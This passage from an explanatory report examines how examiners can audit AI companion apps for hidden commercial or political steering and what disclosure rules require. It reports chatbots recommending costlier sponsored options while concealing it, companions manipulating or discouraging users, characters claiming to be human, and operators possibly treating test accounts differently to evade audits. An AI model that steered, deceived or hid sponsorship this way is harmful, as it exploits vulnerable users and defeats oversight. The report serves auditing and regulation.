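Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives a 95% interval of about 1.6 to 6.4 points. Zero lies outside it, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The companion probably mentions the app more often to lonely users, though the true gap could be quite small.

The formula assumes that the conversations are independent, which is doubtful when the companion remembers earlier ones. A companion that has recommended the app once may keep asking how it is going. If each group's 500 conversations came from 50 accounts with ten conversations each, and results from the same account had a correlation of 0.3, the standard error would be about 1.9 times as large (√(1 + 9 × 0.3)). The interval would then run from just below zero to almost 9 points, so the examiner could no longer rule out chance. Adding accounts would help her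 more than adding conversations to the accounts she has.

Testing many brands also produces false alarms. If a companion favours none of 20 brands and the examiner tests each separately at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one "significant" difference is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, assuming the tests are independent. Hagar used Holm's correction, which requires stronger evidence when a study makes more comparisons. The examiner can also look for brands with suspicious counts in one batch of conversations, then test only those brands in a fresh batch.

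### Steering that reaches only a few people

A second invented example concerns rare steering. Suppose an operator steers 1% of its users, chosen at random. Each test account has a 99% chance of not being among them, so the chance that 300 accounts all miss the steering is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049, or about 5%.

An examiner testing 300 accounts would expect only about three to be steered, and she would still have to recognise them. If the companion mentions a sleep app to just one account, that looks like ordinary variation until she questions the companion again from that account.

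The calculation also fails if the operator does not choose whom to steer at random. Suppose the 1% are recently bereaved people who write after midnight, and none of the test accounts fits that description. All 300 accounts will miss the steering, and so would 30,000. An operator has commercial reasons to target vulnerable people, and the simulations by Williams and colleagues produced such targeting without anyone asking for it.

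An examiner does better to guess which users would be worth targeting and build accounts that resemble them. If the steering reached a fifth of bereaved night-time users, the chance of 20 convincing accounts all missing it would be only about 1% (0.8²⁰). How the operator makes money can suggest whom to imitate, but the audit will still miss steering aimed at any vulnerability the examiner did not think to simulate.

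### What published audits have found

Juneja and Lomidze's study is a close template for testing a real companion app. A language model played nine users with depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress, an eating disorder or the misogynistic beliefs of the "incel" community. A second model checked that each message stayed in character. Over 25 scenarios and 1,674 exchanges, 15.2% of Replika's replies were harmful. Character.AI's replies were harmful in 35.7% of 1,586 exchanges. Replika told a depressed user "You don't need anyone else. I'm here for you", and in some conversations it encouraged users to share their bank details.

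This study tested safety rather than steering. All nine users were vulnerable, so the results can't show whether the apps treat vulnerable people differently from others. The farewell audit by De Freitas and colleagues measured pressure on users to stay more directly, but it used short conversations without a long history.

Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test prompts or simulated conversations, are cheaper to run. *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) used 368 prompts to look for 31 companionship behaviours in four general models. All four encouraged companionship much more often than they kept boundaries. *DarkBench* (2025) has 660 prompts in six categories, including brand bias and attempts to retain the user. *CompanionBench* (2026) tests companionship in Chinese and English and distinguishes a warm tone from useful support. Models built for role-play ranked near the bottom,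 even though they were the most immersive. A good score for a model does not rule out problems in a companion built on it, because the benchmark did not test the operator's instructions or memory store.

Most of the evidence on hidden advertising comes from experiments in which researchers write the instructions themselves. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, told 23 models to act as flight-booking assistants and encouraged them, without insisting, to favour certain airlines. Each model could recommend a cheap flight or a sponsored one that cost about twice as much. Eighteen of them recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. On average, the models recommended it to 64% of users who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor. The researchers picked the sponsoring airlines at random for each trial, so a general bias towards one airline could not explain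 the result.

*TourMart* (Liu, 2026) simulated both the travel agent and the traveller. The same traveller considered the same holiday twice, once after a sales message from an agent that knew about its commission and once after a plain description. The sales message produced 7.7 extra acceptances per 100 pairs of decisions when one model played the traveller, and 3.5 when the other did. These experiments measure what happens when an operator asks for steering, but they are not evidence that any operator has done so. An outsider testing a real companion also cannot choose the sponsors at random or switch the commission off.

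Political audits have found large differences in how chatbots treat different users. The table gives Timoneda's results on abortion for five groups of users, from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. A score of 0 means that abortion should always be illegal, and 10 means that it should always be legal.

| System (mid-2026) | Answers that took no position | Lowest and highest average position among the user groups |
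|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 4.82 and 8.40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0.09 and 8.21 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 6.65 and 8.35 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.07 and 4.05 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | Moderate when it took a position |
| Gemma 4 | 100% | None |

Claude took a position in 35% of its answers to strong conservatives but only 3% of those to everyone else. An examiner who averaged all the replies would miss this difference. A system that refuses everyone and one that tells each side what it wants to hear can both average 5. Averages can also hide changes between versions. Grok 3 adapted its answers on abortion to both liberals and conservatives, while Grok 4.3 adapted them only to conservatives.

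Hagar's experiment is the most relevant to a companion's memory. In 3,000 trials, six models answered questions about the 2026 American midterm elections, and each question always came with the same search results. One saved sentence about a user's favourite publisher made that publisher 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to appear among the first three sources. A note that the user distrusted mainstream media and was developing a theory about the election raised Claude Opus 5.5's rate of citing a misinformation article from 24% to 54%. OpenAI's three models never cited a misinformation article. Nobody had told any model to slant its sources, but an outsider who saw the same result in a companion could easily mistake it for the effect of a political instruction.

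None of these audits measures how the replies affect people. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. They gave the model a hidden goal in conversations about public policy, finance or health, and in some versions also told it to use manipulative tactics. How often it used such tactics did not consistently predict whether people changed their minds or behaviour. Counting guilt trips in a transcript therefore measures how often a companion attempts manipulation but not whether it succeeds.

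In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), researchers gave a chatbot a deliberately restrained instruction to persuade its users covertly. The effect was statistically significant but small, partly because persuasive conversations are rare in ordinary use. If every test account asks about immigration, an audit cannot measure how often the subject would otherwise come up. Testers should therefore use some accounts only for everyday chat.

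### How an audit can mislead

Chatbots give different answers to the same question even when nobody is steering them. Search Engine Land reports that SparkToro, an audience-research company, had 600 volunteers run 12 prompts through ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI nearly 3,000 times. Repeating a prompt produced the same list of brands less than 1% of the time. If two friends' companions recommend different sleep apps, that is therefore almost no evidence of steering. Search Engine Journal's *AI Recommendations Change With Nearly Every Query* reports that the share of answers naming a brand was steadier than the brand's rank, so the examiner should count how often each brand is mentioned over many runs.

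Simulated users can also behave unlike real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 language models playing users, and found the models too cooperative, too uniform and not frustrated enough. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated users substituted least well for speakers of African American and Indian English. Early simulated users in the mental-health test *VERA-MH* (2026) wrote several tidy paragraphs at a time and thanked the chatbot profusely, until its developers corrected them. A companion may respond differently to such users than to someone who writes "cant sleep again" at 2 a.m.

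Even a careful repeat of a study can give a different result because the model has changed. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the sponsored-flight test and found that GPT-4o recommended the expensive flight 45% of the time, compared with about 71% in the original study. They think this is most likely because the name "GPT-4o" covers several versions. The wording of the request mattered even more. When the user asked for a neutral comparison table first, the average rate across ten open models fell from 46.9% to 1.0%. Asking for a table is therefore useful for shoppers, but an examiner who did the same would miss nearly all the steering.

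Many audits use another AI model to grade the replies, and its mistakes can badly distort the results. In an early run, Maier and colleagues gave their grader too little room to finish its reasoning, and they measured a 4.7% rate of sponsored recommendations, while the original study implied about 65%. Because of another error, the grader had access to the chatbot's private reasoning and counted the word "sponsoring" there as disclosure to the user. The measured rate of concealment was 3%, compared with about 96% in the original study.

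A grader's accuracy can be high simply because most replies are harmless. Juneja and Lomidze's grader matched human judgements of harm 86.8% of the time. But if about 15% of replies in the checked sample were harmful, as in the whole set, a grader that called every reply harmless would have scored about 85%. The number of harmful replies the grader missed and the number of harmless ones it flagged are more informative. Using two AI graders helps only if they make different mistakes. Timoneda's two graders came from different companies, yet their scores correlated at 0.92 with each other and at only 0.74 with a human coder's.

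A model may favour a brand or an opinion because of its training. Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs*, asked Gemini, GPT and DeepSeek more than 2,000 questions and found that the two American models markedly favoured American brands and culture. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) traced brand preferences through the stages of a model's training and checked 102 publicly available models, although its short questions may not reflect how people really use them. In Sweden's 2026 election, the chatbots tested in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) tended towards the positions of the Social Democrats, the largest party. That could reflect how common such views are in Swedish text, rather than anyone's instruction.

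### Telling a paid mention from an innocent one

A paid mention and an unpaid one can use the same words, so the examiner has to look at the circumstances. As when tracing a political slant, it helps to compare the companion's replies about a brand with those of the underlying model, those of other companions built on it, and the companion's own earlier replies. Payment is also more likely if the mentions appear only in countries where the app is advertising. A link with a referral code is better evidence than any of these, because it usually means that someone earns credit for the sale.

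If the companion searches the web, it may repeat a seller's marketing even though the seller paid the operator nothing. In *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026), adding a phrase such as "Sold 50k+ units" to a product's description reduced the accuracy of models' recommendations by 18.5 to 24.5%.

These clues can mislead in both directions. An operator might take money from a brand its model already favoured, and the replies would not change. It might also make the companion mention the app to everyone because the staff like it. No outside test can show whether the operator was paid, who gave an instruction, or whether the operator knew about behaviour its model had learned. Those answers depend on the operator's records.

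An outside test cannot prove that a companion is free of steering, because it covers only the profiles, subjects and dates that the examiner tried. An operator could also recognise automated accounts by their regular timing and treat them more carefully than real users. Having people run some of the conversations by hand on ordinary phones makes the test harder to detect.

### Using real people's conversations

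Donated chat logs avoid the problem of unrealistic test accounts because they come from real users, some of them deeply attached, and may cover years. The Character.AI survey by Zhang and colleagues and the study of deceptive patterns by Hiniker and colleagues both used donated logs.

Donated chats make causes harder to identify, though. If lonely donors heard about the sleep app more often, they may have complained more about their sleep. Comparing replies to similar messages, or the same person's chats before and after an update, reduces this problem. The donors are also unusual. About four in five of the Character.AI users in that survey gave no chats. People with something embarrassing in their logs are probably less likely to share them, although they may be most open to pressure.

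The two methods work well together. An examiner can look for suspicious patterns in donated logs, then test them with matched accounts that use the donors' own phrasing, with identifying details removed. She can use the logs to choose which vulnerabilities to simulate, and the matched accounts to check whether those vulnerabilities change the companion's behavior.

Privacy limits what she can publish. A log may reveal a sister's illness or a husband's affair, and neither person agreed to take part. De Freitas and colleagues released their data and code, but ethics-board restrictions kept them from sharing the chatbot conversations. Other researchers can repeat the calculations but can't check how the team interpreted each reply.

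### Legal and ethical limits

Test accounts often break an app's terms of service, which commonly forbid false identities and automated use. Researchers in the United States have also worried about violating the federal anti-hacking law. Juneja and Lomidze cite two court decisions, *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020) and *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), and a 2022 Justice Department policy as support for good-faith research on platforms. The decisions and the policy lower the risk of prosecution, but an operator can still close the accounts or sue for breach of contract, and other countries have their own rules. An examiner should get legal advice first, use no more accounts than she needs, and avoid accessing other people's data.

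Tests with simulated users can still harm real people. Juneja and Lomidze held regular check-ins for their team and let members rotate away from the most distressing scenarios. A test account that threatens suicide could also take up the time of a human moderator who has real users to help. Many universities do not treat audits with fake accounts as research on human subjects, but the TikTok audit had ethics approval anyway.

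Experiments on real people need stricter limits. Akbulut and colleagues kept the stakes low and afterwards gave participants a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz to make sure they understood what had happened. No ethics committee should allow researchers to test whether a companion can talk a grieving widow out of her savings. Evidence of harm that serious has to come from people who have already suffered it.

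## Telling users what is influencing the conversation

An outside test can show that a companion recommends a sleep app unusually often to lonely people, but not who paid for the recommendation. The operator could tell the user. Suppose a companion recommends the app to an exhausted woman at midnight. Most laws on companions require the operator to tell her only that she is talking to software. The operator could also tell her that the app's maker paid for the mention, which saved facts about her led to it, what the operator wants from the conversation, and when the companion's instructions or model were last changed.

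### What the law requires now

The main duties come from California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) and Article 50 of the EU AI Act. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) set out the Commission's interpretation of Article 50, but only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative one.

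| Law | Who must receive the notice | When |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 (since January 2026) | Anyone, if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the companion is human; known minors in every case | No set time for adults; for known minors, at least every three hours, with a reminder to take a break |
| New York, Section 1702 (since 5 November 2025) | Every user | At the start of an interaction, though once a day is enough, and at least every three hours while it continues |
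| EU, Article 50(1) (since 2 August 2026) | Everyone, unless the AI is obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person | By the first interaction at the latest |

The Digital Omnibus postponed other parts of the AI Act but left the August date in place (Ravia and Hammer, 2026, *European Commission Publishes Final Guidelines on AI Transparency Obligations*).

An adult in California who downloads an app sold as an "AI girlfriend" may never receive a notice, because a reasonable person would not be misled. The law firm Skadden notes in *New California 'Companion Chatbot' Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) that the law does not explain how to apply the reasonable-person test, and suggests that cautious companies may want to notify people anyway.

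A woman in New York who talks to her companion from 8 p.m. to 2:30 a.m. would see three notices. None would have to disclose that someone had paid to promote the sleep app. A user who talked for 75 minutes, the daily average on Character.AI, would see only the first notice.

The Commission lists AI companions among the systems that Article 50 covers. It rejects notices that appear only in the terms and conditions, as well as vague references to an "assistant". But the notice only has to disclose the system's "artificial, non-human nature". The Commission says AI agents, which book, buy or negotiate for someone, should also disclose whom they are acting for. A companion that recommends an advertiser's product is in a similar position, so it would make sense to expect the same disclosure from it.

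California considered going further. A July 2025 analysis by the State Assembly's privacy committee describes a version of SB 243 that would have required reminders every three hours for all users and made operators take reasonable steps to stop companions from encouraging more use. The final law contains neither rule for adults.

Newer state laws have other priorities. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) describes Connecticut's SB 5 as mainly a measure to protect minors. California's SB 300, still a bill in August 2026, included measures against manipulative engagement techniques. A 2025 Utah law came closest to addressing commercial steering. It requires mental-health chatbots to identify advertisements and disclose sponsorship, but it does not cover companions in general. Ordinary advertising law may also require a label on a paid reply.

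### Whether knowing it is an AI changes anything

A notice that the companion is an AI exposes one kind of deception, in which a company passes software off as a person. It would help a man who believed that a real woman was writing to him and needed money, but it would not help him tell an honest reply from a sponsored or politically slanted one.

There is also good evidence that the notice does little to weaken persuasion. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o supporting one of four little-discussed policies, such as paying college athletes. The researchers randomly told people that the author was an expert AI model or a human policy expert, or told them nothing about the author.

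The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 0-to-100 scale. The AI label made a difference of only 0.11 points compared with no label (95% interval −1.73 to 1.96). Nearly everyone who saw the AI label believed it, so disbelief can't explain the result. But people read a single message and did not have a conversation.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* reports a July 2026 test in which 1,500 British adults had live conversations with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. One group saw a label, first on a card they had to look at for at least ten seconds before the chat and then on a banner throughout. Support for the policy rose by 13.1 points in this group and by 12.6 points in the group without a label. The researchers could rule out the label having an effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction.

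The likely reason is that people already knew they were talking to an AI. Afterwards, 98 to 99% of participants in every group said so, including those who had seen no label. Almost 30% of the people without a label remembered seeing one.

The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment with a conflicting result, in which people judged arguments less persuasive when a label credited them to an AI rather than a human. But an argument can change people's views even if they rate it poorly. Gallegos and colleagues measured the change in people's own views, which is more relevant to steering.

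In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested labels in conversations closer to those people usually have with companions. They asked 2,610 people to talk to a chatbot about a real quarrel or social conflict, and instructed the chatbot to treat their behaviour as justified. A banner reading "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect on how much people trusted the chatbot, how sure they were that they had been in the right, or whether they meant to repair the relationship.

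### Reminders for people who are already attached

In a February 2026 opinion paper, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo dispute the idea behind regular reminders, that people get attached to chatbots because they forget they are talking to software. People in relationships with chatbots generally know what they are talking to and become attached anyway, according to the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee's summary of the paper, *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say*. Many confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge them or gossip. A reminder could therefore encourage them to confide more and become more attached.

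Reminding users that a companion isn't human could also hurt them. Some people take comfort from a companion and are sad that it isn't a person. If a woman has just written that nobody else listens to her, a reminder that her companion is not human may make her feel lonelier. Campos-Castillo also warns that a reminder could strengthen a suicidal user's wish to leave this world and join the chatbot. One young person who died by suicide expressed that wish in their last message.

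These concerns are not based on measured effects. The paper is an opinion piece, and one final message is not enough to show that reminders cause such thoughts. A trial could randomly assign companion users to different reminder schedules and track their loneliness, use and self-disclosure for several months, with crisis support available. Until there is such a trial, Laestadius's suggestion that operators may need to pause reminders at certain moments seems sensible. But New York's law requires a reminder at least every three hours of continuing conversation, whatever the user is talking about.

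A reminder to take a break interrupts a long session and gives the user a chance to stop, which could be useful even if she already knows the companion is an AI.

### Characters that claim to be human

A notice on the screen can also contradict what the character says. In November 2026, the legal scholar Andelka Phillips asked characters on several companion apps whether they were human. She published some of their replies in *The Ticker Tape*, an article for the Foundation for Information Policy Research, a British research body.

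A time traveller on Character.AI answered "Yes, I am", and a version of Oscar Wilde on the app replied, "I am quite human, I assure you". A time traveller on Kindroid claimed to have been born human and to bleed. One Nastia character claimed to be "fully flesh and blood", while another admitted to being "not quite human". A Nomi character replied, "I definitely think I'm human". Only Pi said plainly that it was an AI.

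On four of the five apps, at least one character claimed to be human. The quotations come from a handful of characters, so they can't show how common such replies are. An examiner repeating the test should ask many characters, several times each. The examiner should also photograph the whole screen, because a label beside the chat changes what a user would reasonably believe.

Some of the replies are more misleading than others. Nobody is likely to think they are talking to Oscar Wilde, who died in 1900. The "flesh and blood" reply is more worrying because it came at the start of an ordinary conversation, with no obvious story to explain it.

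Many people want fiction, and a companion that keeps breaking character would be a poor one. Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys argue in *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots* (2027) that human-like qualities are essential to what these apps offer. They add that some of these qualities come from the language itself and may not be fully under the developers' control.

One solution is for the app to disclose outside the story that the character is software. It could display a small permanent label and add a line beneath the reply whenever a user asks whether the character is human. Wilde could then stay in character while the app confirmed that he was software. The operator also wouldn't have to guess whether the question was sincere.

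Choosing a story does not mean agreeing to everything the operator puts in it. For example, a user who asks for a vampire boyfriend has agreed to be told that he is 400 years old, but not to a wine company paying to have him drink its wine.

### Labels on paid replies

A label on a paid reply would expose the sleep app's sponsor if the user notices and understands it. Research on native advertising, which imitates the articles or posts around it, suggests that many people won't.

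In *The effects of disclosure format on native advertising recognition and audience perceptions*, Amazeen and Wojdynski (2018) surveyed 800 American adults, most of whom read a labelled, bank-sponsored article about mobile banking. Fewer than one in ten recognised it as advertising. In *Going Native*, Hyman and Franklyn tested 16 native advertisements from several platforms. Respondents identified them as paid content in 37% of answers, compared with 81% for ordinary advertisements, and modest changes to the labels improved recognition considerably.

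Earlier experiments that Amazeen and Wojdynski review found that large, high-contrast labels helped, and that labels within the article worked better than those above the headline. In one experiment, "advertising" or "sponsored" worked better than vaguer wording, although other research shows that many readers don't realise "sponsored" means someone paid.

Companies have a reason to choose the weaker designs, because people who recognised the bank's article as an advertisement thought less of the publisher. A companion operator has even more to lose, since it sells the feeling that the companion is on the user's side.

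Chatbot experiments also give little reason to think small labels work. Many people missed the label they were shown in a study by Tang and colleagues, and labels did not significantly reduce sponsored choices in a bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues. When the researchers later revealed which books were sponsored, people who had seen labels were put off about as much as people the chatbot had persuaded without labels. Perhaps people had not really taken in the labels, or only cared once someone explained that the chatbot had been trying to persuade them.

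Here are two possible notices for the same reply. Suppose the companion writes, "You sound worn out. Try Moonrest tonight, it might help you switch off." Moonrest is an invented app whose maker pays for each installation. A useless notice, in grey type at the bottom of the screen, would read:

> Some content may be personalised or supported by our partners. Learn more.

A good notice would appear inside the message, in type at least as large as the reply:

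> Paid advertisement. Moonrest's maker pays us if you install it from this chat. We placed this here because you wrote tonight that you can't sleep. We have not compared it with other sleep apps. [See the reply without the advertisement] [Turn off advertisements in my chats]

The grey notice is true of every reply, sponsored or not, so she learns nothing from it about this one. The word "partners" hides the payment, and "may" makes the sentence almost impossible to disprove. The good notice identifies who wanted the recommendation there and what she wrote that triggered it. If she is suspicious, she can ask for a neutral comparison table, a request that nearly eliminated sponsored recommendations from the open models Maier and colleagues tested.

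The app, not the language model, should generate the notice, because a model instructed to sell might soften the wording or deny that anyone had paid. Nobody has tested this exact notice. Some users would probably be upset to learn that their sleeplessness had triggered an advertisement, but that is a reason to object to the advertisement rather than the notice.

Even a perfect label would miss a lot of steering. It would not cover a preference for Moonrest that the model learned without anyone paying for it, or small criticisms of competing apps in earlier messages. A companion that starts an argument just before the free messages run out is promoting the operator's subscription, but many people would not call that an advertisement. The label would also not cover political slant unless someone had paid for it.

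### Which memories shaped a reply

A notice about memory would show the user what the companion has saved about her and which of those facts it used in a reply. It could reveal that the companion mentions a sleep app whenever it retrieves a note about her divorce. A list of saved facts on a settings page wouldn't reveal this, because it wouldn't link each fact to the replies that used it.

The software can easily record which saved facts it added to the model's prompt, but it is harder to establish which of them changed the reply. The operator could offer a button that regenerates the reply without a fact the user chooses. One different reply would prove little, but a user who tried several times might see a pattern. An examiner could run the same test more systematically.

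None of the notices in the table has to include this information, though other rules require related disclosures. The EU's regulation on political advertising makes advertisers who use personal data explain the main criteria and logic behind their targeting. It does not govern chatbots, but *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* proposes its broader approach as a model for them. Data protection law does apply to chatbots. According to Mills, Italy's data protection authority fined Replika's maker €5 million in 2025, partly for a lack of transparency about how it used people's data.

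A memory notice would not show anything that the model works out during the conversation and never saves. If a woman writes in short, unhappy sentences at two in the morning, a model can respond to her mood without using any stored facts. The notice would also look much the same whether the companion used her sister's name to be kind or to sell her something.

### What the operator is trying to achieve

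A notice that tells people the purpose of a conversation has the best experimental support of any discussed here. In the British experiment, a third group saw the same AI label with added text on the card. The added text began, "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion", and named the position the chatbot would argue for. The card then quoted the chatbot's main instructions and revealed that one of them was to hide its goal.

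The chatbot was the same for everyone, but it moved this group by only 6.3 points, about half as much as the others. That was 6.8 points less than with no disclosure (95% interval 4.4 to 9.2). People in this group argued back more in their heads and found the chatbot more manipulative, but they were not noticeably angrier. They also wrote slightly more messages than people who had seen no disclosure.

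They also judged the campaign behind the chatbot more harshly and supported stronger penalties for it. An operator that discloses its purpose when its competitors don't would probably be at a disadvantage, so few are likely to disclose unless a law requires all of them to.

Such a notice would probably help less in a companion. The participants had one conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot, and the notice may become less effective when someone sees the same card every night. The study also tested the purpose, the method and the hidden instruction together, so we can't tell which of them mattered. Even if the notice worked as well in a companion as it did in the study, half of the steering's effect would remain.

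Two of the banners that Ibrahim and colleagues tested warned that the chatbot might agree with people even when they were wrong, and one added that this can harm relationships and well-being. Both slightly lowered people's trust in the chatbot, by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations. Neither detectably changed how right people felt they were in the conflict or whether they meant to repair the relationship, though the uncertainty intervals do not rule out a small benefit. Ibrahim and colleagues fear that such labels may offer "a false sense of protection", since users become warier without becoming harder to influence.

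The two results may differ because the British card told people exactly which view the chatbot was promoting, whereas the warnings described a general tendency that users could easily assume applied to others. People may also find it easier to resist an argument about tax than reassurance about their own behaviour, which is much closer to what companions offer.

A useful notice for a companion should therefore be concrete. "We train this companion on the conversations that bring people back, and we earn money when you subscribe" gives a user something to consider when the companion begs her to stay, unlike "Our mission is to support your well-being." Even a concrete notice would omit any habit the model learned without anyone at the company intending it, and it would be useless if the company lied.

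### What has changed

A notice of changes tells users when the operator has edited the companion's instructions or replaced its model. It would help explain why a companion turned cold overnight or began to avoid a subject. It could also expose a sudden political turn like Grok's, unless whoever made the edit bypassed the system that records edits. None of the notices in the table has to mention such changes.

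A good change-log entry would give the date, what changed and the expected effect, rather than saying only "We have made improvements to your experience." For example, it could read, "3 December: we replaced the model. Replies may be shorter. We also told companions to mention our paid plan when free messages run low." Users could then decide whether they minded, and an examiner would know which dates to compare in donated chats.

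The notice would not cover steering that had been there since the first day. It could also fail to cover a gradual shift across many small updates, each seemingly too minor to announce, or a change by the model's supplier that the operator didn't know about. When an operator tries a new version on a tenth of its users, those users need to know that they are in the test. If the operator only announced that "some people may see changes", they wouldn't know whether they were included.

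Attaching all this information to every message would soon teach people to ignore it. The European Commission warns about this "banner blindness" in its guidelines. A better design would keep the AI label small and permanent, show payment notices only on paid replies, and link each reply to one page listing the operator's aims, the saved facts and the history of changes.

### Who has to act on a notice

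One objection to disclosure is that it makes the user responsible for protecting herself. The company can keep its profitable design, add a sentence about it, and answer complaints by saying she was told. She would have to read the notice, work out what it implied, and resist a companion she loves, perhaps late at night after a bad day. The people who most need protection are likely to be the least able to do this.

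The experiments support part of this objection. The AI label had no measurable effect, most people overlook labels on native advertising, and even the full account of the chatbot's purpose only halved its influence. A law that allowed companies to steer users as long as they gave notice would protect the companies more than the users.

The laws in force can require a notice as a minimum without making it a defence. The Commission's guidelines make clear that meeting Article 50 does not make a system lawful in other respects, and SB 243 does not change an operator's duties under other laws.

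The main reply to the objection is that a notice is useful even if the user never reads it, because it commits the company to a factual claim. Suppose a company states that nobody pays for its companion's recommendations, and a regulator finds a contract that pays the company two dollars for every installation of Moonrest. The regulator can compare the statement with the contract, without having to prove what the model "intended" or how the reply affected a particular user's judgement. If the law requires a label on every paid reply, a missing label is also a violation, whereas without that requirement the company could argue that its silence misled no one.

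Private lawsuits can work similarly. SB 243 lets someone injured by a violation recover the greater of her actual losses or $1,000 per violation, plus legal fees. For now, she could sue an operator that failed to disclose that a misleadingly human companion was an AI, but not one that only failed to disclose a sponsor.

This reply works only for notices specific enough to be proved false. A regulator can disprove "Moonrest's maker did not pay for this", but would struggle to disprove "some content may be supported by our partners". Anyone drafting a disclosure rule should therefore ask what evidence would show that a company had broken it, and whether an outsider could get that evidence.

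## Opening records and systems to inspectors

An outsider would need to see an operator's contracts, instructions and logs to check its claim that nobody pays for its companion's recommendations. Companion companies publish almost none of these, and some even leave legally required information out of their privacy policies.

### What companion companies publish now

For the AI Accountability Lab's *AI Companions* (2026), researchers at Trinity College Dublin read the terms and privacy policies of Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. According to *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026), the same team began with more than 130 apps and chose the five with the most users among those that focus on simulated relationships and let users customise their characters.

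The researchers compared the policies with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an EU privacy law of which Britain has kept its own version. The law requires a company to tell people what it uses their data for, on what legal basis, and who receives it. Linky and Nomi reserved the right to use personal data for "any purpose", which does not meet the requirement to name specific purposes. HiWaifu did not make clear whether it shares conversations with other companies. Replika said in one place that its marketing was based on consent and in another that users must opt out, which the lab believes makes the consent invalid.

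All five companies mention using people's data to train AI. None discloses which language models its app runs on, or whether it trains them itself or sends data to a supplier. Replika treats training as necessary for providing the service, which implies that users have no say in it. The lab doubts that this is lawful, since Replika could run a user's companion without training future models on that user's chats. In 2023 Replika said in its terms that it hosted and trained its own models, but by March 2026 the terms referred to outside models and providers. Readers could learn from the new terms that another company now influences the replies, but not which one.

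All five also acknowledge tracking users and using data for advertising. Replika says it does not share the resulting profiles, while Linky leaves this unclear. Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi mention advertising that follows people across websites, which normally relies on profiles, but they don't mention profiling. Someone who tells her companion about her insomnia can't tell from these policies whether that will affect the ads she sees.

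Only Replika had clearly appointed an EU representative, which the GDPR requires of companies based outside the EU. An Irish regulator might therefore have trouble finding someone to answer questions about the other apps.

These are researchers' readings of the policies, not court rulings, and a vague policy does not show that a company steers anyone. The lab also goes too far when it infers intent from an app's design, because its count of 276 "dark patterns" (interface designs that benefit the company at the user's expense) used a definition that disregards the designer's intent. A designer may have copied an oversized "subscribe" button from another app without much thought. Records of why the company chose the button would be better evidence of intent.

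*Companionship without privacy*, an older review of Replika, Chai, Character.AI and Pi, had already found that none of them stated how long it kept conversations or who received personal data. Makers of general assistants publish more, but they spread it across separate documents. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) examined six large developers and found that all of them trained on users' chats by default, and that OpenAI alone relied on at least six separate policies.

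### Published prompts and specifications

An operator could publish its complete system prompt and a behaviour specification, which describes how it wants the companion to behave. The specification should cover when the companion may mention products, discuss politics or discourage someone from leaving. Anyone could then check the prompt for an instruction to recommend Moonrest, the invented sleep app, and testers could compare the companion's replies with the specification. xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts after an employee's unauthorised edit, so at least one large company considered publishing them practical.

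A published prompt is weak evidence on its own, though, because the operator's software can add text during a conversation. The advertising system that Tang and colleagues built chose a product to match the topic, then told the chatbot to promote it. An operator could publish the full standing prompt without disclosing these added instructions.

The prompt may also differ between users. Companies test new versions on a fraction of their users and adapt their services to different countries, so the published prompt could be accurate for most users but not for the few whom the operator steers.

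Inspectors also cannot tell from a prompt what a model learned in training. Chai's system chose the replies most likely to keep people talking, though no instruction told it to. A model whose prompt reads "be honest and kind" could still have learned to start quarrels.

An inspector with access to the operator's systems can deal with the first two problems by using digital fingerprints, which programmers call hashes. A fingerprint is a short code that a computer calculates from a text. Changing one character changes the code, and nobody can feasibly write a different text that produces the same one. The check would work like this:

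1. The operator gives the inspector every set of instructions it uses, including any text that its software can add later, and the fingerprint of each.
2. For every reply, the software records the fingerprints of the instructions that the model received.
3. The inspector lists all the different fingerprints in a month's records. If the operator disclosed three sets of instructions and the records contain five fingerprints, it has two to explain.

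The list covers every user, so it would expose a special prompt for recently bereaved people, whom outside testers might not think to imitate. A dishonest operator could still record false fingerprints, so the inspector should also capture some requests as they reach the model. If the operator rents its model, the supplier receives the same text and may have its own copy.

The inspector can look for the effects of training by running the operator's model without a system prompt. If the model still recommends Moonrest to tired users, the published prompt is not the main cause.

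### Dated change logs

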